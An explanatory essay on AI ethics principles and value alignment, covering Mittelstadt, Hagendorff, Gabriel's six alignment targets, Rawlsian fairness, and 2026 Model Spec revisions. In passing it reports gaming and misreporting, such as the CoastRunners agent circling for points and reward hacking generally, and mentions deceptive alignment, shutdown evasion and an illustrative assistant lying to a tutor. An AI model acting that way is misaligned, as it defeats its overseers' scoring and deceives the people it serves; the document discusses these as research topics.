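AI4People borrowed four of its five principles from medical ethics. Mittelstadt, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Floridi, argued that these principles work in medicine because of the supports around them, and that AI development lacks four of those supports.

Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Their companies owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users or the people a system is used to judge.

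Medicine also has a long professional history and has learned from its terrible failures. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the abusive Tuskegee study in the United States helped prompt new research rules in the 1970s. The American Medical Association has been revising its code since 1847. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They may also never see the people their decisions harm.

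Hospitals rely on ethics committees, professional boards and precedents to turn principles into decisions. Doctors rarely reason directly from a word like "justice". Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to ship a product.

Finally, a negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise, but a member expelled from the ACM can keep programming.

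Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles may conceal deep disagreement, which emerges only when someone has to build a system. Gabriel shares this doubt. Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk AI, such as facial recognition for the police, and giving researchers access to commercial projects. He also wants ethicists to question whole organisations and their business models, not just the behaviour of individual engineers.

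Some of these differences can change. Legislators can create accountability, and Mittelstadt says the principled approach would count as a success if it led to regulation with clear fiduciary duties towards users. The EU's AI Act goes part of the way by giving providers of AI systems legal duties, but it does not require them to put users' interests before their own, as a doctor must with a patient.

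### Ethics as a service

*Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021), which Floridi co-wrote, answered this criticism in *Minds and Machines*. It argues that critics are wrong to fault principles for being too vague to use. It compares them to a constitution, which gives no direct help with regulating medical appliances but provides a foundation for more specific laws. However, courts enforce many constitutions, and they don't enforce principles documents, so the analogy also supports Mittelstadt.

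Morley and colleagues reviewed the tools meant to turn principles into practice and concede that they found little evidence that any of them worked. Many tools could detect a problem, such as a biased dataset, but gave little help in fixing it. Developers could also pick whichever tool suited them, or treat the exercise as a one-time formality.

Their proposal takes its name from cloud computing, where a provider runs the basic infrastructure and customers build their own software on top. An independent board would write an ethical code with the people a company's products affect. It would also approve a list of tools and regularly audit the whole company. The company's developers would decide what each principle means for a particular product, choose tools from the list, and publish their reasons. They would review the product during design and development and after release.

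This is a sensible division of labour, since outsiders know too little about the product and insiders have too much at stake, but it was largely untested. Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre, was trying out parts of it with start-ups. The centre had employed three of the paper's authors, and Floridi chaired its ethics board. The paper calls for a procedure for shutting down systems that breach the code but does not say what would happen if a company refused, so Mittelstadt's point about accountability still applies.

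### Present harms and advanced AI

Hagendorff also writes that the guidelines do not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Hagendorff called this the "most striking" omission in the preprint, but wrote in the published version that it can be justified because AGI is "purely speculative".

This is wrong as a description of his sample. The Asilomar principles cover recursive self-improvement and the upper limits of AI, and AI4People repeats both points. OpenAI's Charter is about AGI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) note in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the White House's 2016 report on the future of AI, which also appears to be in the sample, mentions long-term concerns about AGI. Hagendorff's table has no row for the subject, so his counts don't include any of this. He could fairly have said that the guidelines rarely discussed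 it.

His explanation also has problems. He writes that fear of superintelligence is more common among people without technical experience, and that "real" experts generally find the idea of such AI rather absurd. Yet in the same paragraph he says that significant parts of the AI community think AGI and its dangers are likely. Two of the companies in his sample, OpenAI and DeepMind, were trying to build AGI.

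In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed to bridge the divide between researchers on present harms and those on advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the trouble, because they run together four separate choices:

- *Capabilities*: whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones
- *Impacts*: whether to study immediate effects or those far in the future
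- *Certainty*: whether to work on well-understood problems or speculative ones
- *Extremity*: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest

Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom had not claimed it was coming soon. In their view, the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risks in advance. Hagendorff's objection that AGI is uncertain has a similar gap, because people who worry about AGI mostly stress how bad the outcome could be, and both can be right.

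The four choices also point to work that neither group was doing much of, such as asking whether today's biased algorithms could entrench inequality for generations. Clearer terms make it easier to see what the argument is about, though they will not settle how to divide money and attention between the problems.

By 2024 safety had become one of the main topics in the academic literature. In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, also published in *Minds and Machines*, Hagendorff (2024) reviewed 179 papers and reports on systems that produce text, images and other content. He found 378 ethical issues and sorted them into 19 topics. Fairness was by far the most discussed. Safety came second, with the catastrophic risks of AGI among its main concerns. Accountability was less prominent than in the 2020 paper. That paper covered guidelines and this one covered research, so the contrast does not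 show that guidelines had changed.

Alignment ranked ninth, but the ranking understates its prominence because Hagendorff counted deceptive and power-seeking behaviour under safety, although alignment researchers study both. His alignment category covered problems such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

Hagendorff remained sceptical, and in the preprint of the review he counted deceptive alignment and shutdown evasion among "fictitious threats", though he cites his own paper "Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models". He also thought the literature kept repeating claims about present harms, such as carbon emissions and leaks of personal data, without enough evidence. On alignment, he reported a central debate about how to select the right values, and uncertainty about who has the standing to supply the feedback from which AI systems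 learn them.

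## Gabriel: what should AI be aligned with, and who decides?

In 2020, *Minds and Machines* published Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which discusses which values to select for AI and who has the standing to supply them. Four years later, Hagendorff reported a debate about both questions in the same journal. Gabriel argues that the technical and normative parts of alignment affect each other, that "aligned" can mean at least six different things, and that the main normative problem is to find principles people can accept as fair rather than to find the true morality.

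Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, posted a version of the paper in January 2020, and the journal published it on 1 October. He takes his definition of intelligence from Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper. He thanks both of them, along with Bostrom, alignment researchers such as Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, and political philosophers such as Joshua Cohen and Henry Shue.

### Can the values wait?

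Gabriel opposes what he calls the simple thesis, the view that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment first and load whatever values they like later. If the thesis is right, engineers need not wait for philosophers to agree.

His first argument against it concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns the behaviour that brings the highest expected total reward. Act utilitarianism has the same structure, with the happiness of all sentient creatures in place of the reward, so utilitarian values should be relatively easy to load into such an agent.

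Rights are harder to build into an agent, because greater benefits elsewhere do not outweigh them. An agent that loses 1,000 points for violating someone's rights will still violate them whenever it expects to gain 1,001 points by doing so. Designers can try a strict constraint instead, but Gabriel notes that they would have to specify it completely in advance, and that agents trained this way respect it only approximately. Kantian ethics is harder still, because the agent would have to understand what a reason is and apply a hypothetical test to it, which was well beyond most systems in 2020.

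This shows that some values are harder to build into AI than others, and Gabriel claims little more than that. In principle, designers can reward anything, including keeping a promise whatever the consequences. The obstacle for Kantian ethics has also shrunk, since language models now discuss reasons fluently and companies can describe the values they want in ordinary language.

His second argument is about systems that learn values by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and works out what reward would explain it, so nobody has to write the values down. But somebody still has to choose whose behaviour the system learns from, including whether to leave out sociopaths. Observing how people behave also doesn't establish how they ought to behave.

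Gabriel's argument refutes the hope that a clever enough learning method would spare everyone from choosing values. It doesn't really count against the simple thesis, because people who hold that thesis already accept that someone must choose the values and say only that the choice can wait.

### Six things "aligned" could mean

The table lists Gabriel's six targets. The last column is an illustration, not part of his paper. In it, Maya, a student with a half-written essay, tells her AI assistant late one evening, "Finish my essay by nine tomorrow."

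| Target | The assistant does | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she literally says | It adds a closing sentence, so that the essay has an ending |
| Expressed intentions | what she means | It writes the missing half |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | It puts on a television series, because she has given up and watched one before every past deadline |
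| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | It opens her chemistry notes, because she doesn't know that Friday's exam counts for far more than the essay |
| Interests | what is objectively best for her | It tells her tutor she has flu, gets her an extension and sends her to bed |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | It asks for an extension honestly and helps her plan the rest, which she writes herself |

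Instructions fail because people leave so much unsaid. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got what he asked for. Gabriel's modern example is an agent that researchers trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Many alignment researchers therefore tried to align AI with people's intentions. Gabriel thinks this work is worthwhile but incomplete. People can intend something foolish or cruel, and a system that acts faster than people can direct it will face situations nobody has formed an intention about.

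It is hard to infer what someone wants from their behaviour, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Maya may watch television because she enjoys it or because she is too anxious to write. Emergencies are rare, so there is also little behaviour to show what people want in them. Gabriel's more fundamental objections are moral. People want things that harm them, and some want to harm or control others. People who have always had little may also learn to want little, as the economist Amartya Sen observed, so an AI system that served their preferences would help to keep them poor.

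Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these problems, but Gabriel follows David Hume in thinking that a rational and fully informed person could still want to hurt someone. Some philosophers reply that worthless goals, such as devoting your life to counting blades of grass, are irrational in themselves, but they don't agree on which goals are worthless.

People disagree less about what is in someone's interest, since almost everyone includes health, shelter and education. But something can be in my interest even if I'm not entitled to it. Stealing may benefit me, just as the lie about flu benefits Maya. Aligning AI with people's interests also requires a way to weigh one person's against another's, and to decide whether animals and future generations count.

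Gabriel therefore turns to values, which can cover all of this. He keeps the earlier targets but sets moral limits on them, just as John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows people to do as they wish unless they harm someone else.

A problem with this definition is that the AI system would follow an individual's or a society's beliefs about what is right, and those beliefs may be mistaken. If everyone at Maya's college thought it was fine to lie to tutors, the sixth assistant might behave just like the fifth.

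### "Political not metaphysical"

One way out would be to discover the true moral theory and build that into AI. Gabriel argues that this is the wrong task, in a phrase adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls: the problem of alignment is "political not metaphysical". His argument runs as follows:

1. No moral theory now available is likely to contain the whole truth about morality.
2. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone of it, because reasonable people will go on holding different beliefs about value. Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.
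3. Anyone who built powerful AI around a single theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination.
4. People are free and equal, so nobody should impose values on others in this way.
5. The task is therefore to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

In a footnote, Gabriel applies the second step to MacAskill's method of treating moral theories as voters, which Bogosian had wanted to program into machines. Anyone who used the method would still have to persuade everyone else to accept the weights given to the theories.

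A determined opponent would challenge the fourth step. The claim that people are free and equal is itself a moral belief, and someone who thinks a religious authority should rule will reject it. Gabriel could answer that people who object to having values forced on them already rely on something like that claim.

A more serious problem is that most people can share the same moral error. Many societies have accepted slavery, and animals cannot take part in any agreement, so a process could treat all its participants fairly and still produce something terrible. Gabriel recognises the danger and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, but he doesn't explain how a process could catch a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

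### Is there already a consensus?

Gabriel offers three ways to identify fair principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on principles among people who accept them for different moral or religious reasons.

Such a consensus might exist within one country. For instance, Americans have criticised parole algorithms for violating ideas of fairness that their courts accept. But Gabriel thinks national principles are not enough, because some societies support oppressive practices, societies with different principles come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet.

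Gabriel's best candidate for a global consensus is human rights. Philosophers have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. People may believe in them for different reasons, such as that life is sacred or that human rights reduce suffering.

The rights with the widest support give the least guidance. Most people agree on rights against violence, but these only rule things out, so they don't help Maya's assistant with her essay. Rights to food or health care would give AI developers positive goals, but have much less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, and nobody has fully worked out what they require of a machine.

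Gabriel then turns to the documents that set out principles for AI ethics. He cites the five principles that Jobin and colleagues found in most of their 84 documents, along with four that he credits to the OECD: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. He calls the convergence promising.

The attribution to the OECD is wrong. Those four principles are the EU expert group's, with "explainability" instead of "explicability", and the OECD's list has five. The mistake matters a little for the argument, because the two results that Gabriel compares are less independent than he makes them look. Governments adopted the OECD's principles, but the EU's four came from experts who had drawn on AI4People, which was also one of the 84 documents.

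Gabriel is still cautious about these documents, and asks whether the same words mean the same thing in each one. People can reach an overlapping consensus on fairness while disagreeing about why it matters, but they have to agree on what it is. Some think fairness only rules out biased procedures, while others think it also covers who gains and loses from AI. Gabriel quotes Mittelstadt on this danger.

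He also asks whose agreement it is. Africa, South America and Central Asia had little part in it, and companies narrowly wrote the largest share of the documents. The documents also show what organisations were willing to publish, which is different from what the people affected by AI would accept. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus "may be premature". A real consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support once they had seen the principles in use.

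### Choosing without knowing your place

The second route is to find principles people *would* agree to if nobody could favour themselves. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs.

Gabriel expects people behind the veil of ignorance to choose safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want humans to keep some control, and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On the strictest version of these principles, AI would not count as aligned until it benefited the worst-off people in the world. His main difficulty is that they need to know what they are choosing principles for, since they might want different rules for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that allocates welfare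 payments.

Gabriel later helped to test this route. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants, including two preregistered protocols. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had dense fields and others sparse ones. They chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either raise the group's total harvest by helping mostly in the dense fields or give priority to the worst-off players. Some participants knew which field they would have when they chose, and the others chose without knowing.

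People behind the veil were more likely to prioritize the worst-off, and neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained this. They mentioned fairness more often when giving their reasons, and were more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and might have gained by switching. That last result is the most useful for Gabriel, who wants principles that people still endorse once they live under them.

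It is a limited test of his proposal, however. The veil hid each player's field but not their religion or moral outlook, and reasonable pluralism concerns disagreements of that kind. Participants also chose between two principles that the researchers had written. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they had studied only one kind of situation and that it would be good to repeat the work across more cultures.

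### Adding up people's views

The third route accepts that people disagree and combines their views by a fair rule. This is the subject of social choice theory, and its best-known problem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank three priorities for an AI system:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Privacy | Accuracy | Openness |
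| Ben | Accuracy | Openness | Privacy |
| Chloe | Openness | Privacy | Accuracy |

Two of the three prefer privacy to accuracy, two prefer accuracy to openness, and two prefer openness to privacy, so the majority's ranking is circular. Kenneth Arrow later proved that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few mild conditions that a reasonable rule should meet.

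Gabriel is more hopeful about voting and public debate than about an AI system that continuously adds up everyone's preferences. A vote can give principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot, because people have actually endorsed them. But somebody has to decide beforehand who votes, in what forum, and whether individuals or states are represented, and people will disagree about those decisions too.

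### Who applies the principles?

All three routes end with a set of principles, which is where Gabriel's proposal is most open to criticism. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, so alignment always includes interpretation. The evidence is that in a substantial share of the cases developers use to teach models which of two answers is better, the developers' principles conflict or favour neither answer.

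If so, a fair process could produce principles that everyone accepts and still leave many decisions to whoever trains the model. Two companies could adopt the same principle of fairness and build systems that treat the same loan applicant differently. Razeghi adds that many of these choices show up only in a deployed model's answers, so an audit based on other text can miss them.

Gabriel had asked for principles concrete enough to give detailed guidance. He went further with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims* (2025). They reject two popular targets for alignment, which are human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties. They also think both targets have the wrong kind of justification, because developers owe a justification to everyone the system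 affects, including people who never use it. Their own target is whatever principles fair processes produce, and these can differ between settings.

This is a better answer than the 2020 paper gives, because principles for medical advice can be much more specific than principles for AI in general. It still needs something like a court to settle disputed cases.

### The company's limits

In practice, AI companies write the principles. OpenAI sets out its own in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The revision of 29 October 2026 puts "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

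In Gabriel's terms, a model that follows the Spec acts on a user's intentions, not just their literal instructions, but does not act on their informed preferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can tell a user that they may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. An assistant built this way would tell Maya about Friday's exam but still open her essay rather than the chemistry notes.

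Users can choose only within fixed limits, much as Gabriel recommended. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes human safety and human rights as "paramount" to the company's mission, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged.

The resemblance does not extend to who decides. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026), but it is free to ignore the replies. The revision also removed an instruction to love humanity, as part of what the company described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that the instruction was never a matter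 of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, which is where Razeghi expects the real decisions to be.

Rewriting the document that sets out a model's values is easier than getting the model to follow it, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A company's ability to rewrite such a document in an afternoon therefore does not by itself prove the simple thesis right.

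Research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had mixed results on how well values carry over from training to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the scores, but not the results of separate audits. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

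The most positive results concern faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The agents could check their progress on a public benchmark for each fault. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A benchmark for whether a model treats competing claims fairly would be much harder to write, because people who disagree about fairness would first have to agree on the scoring.
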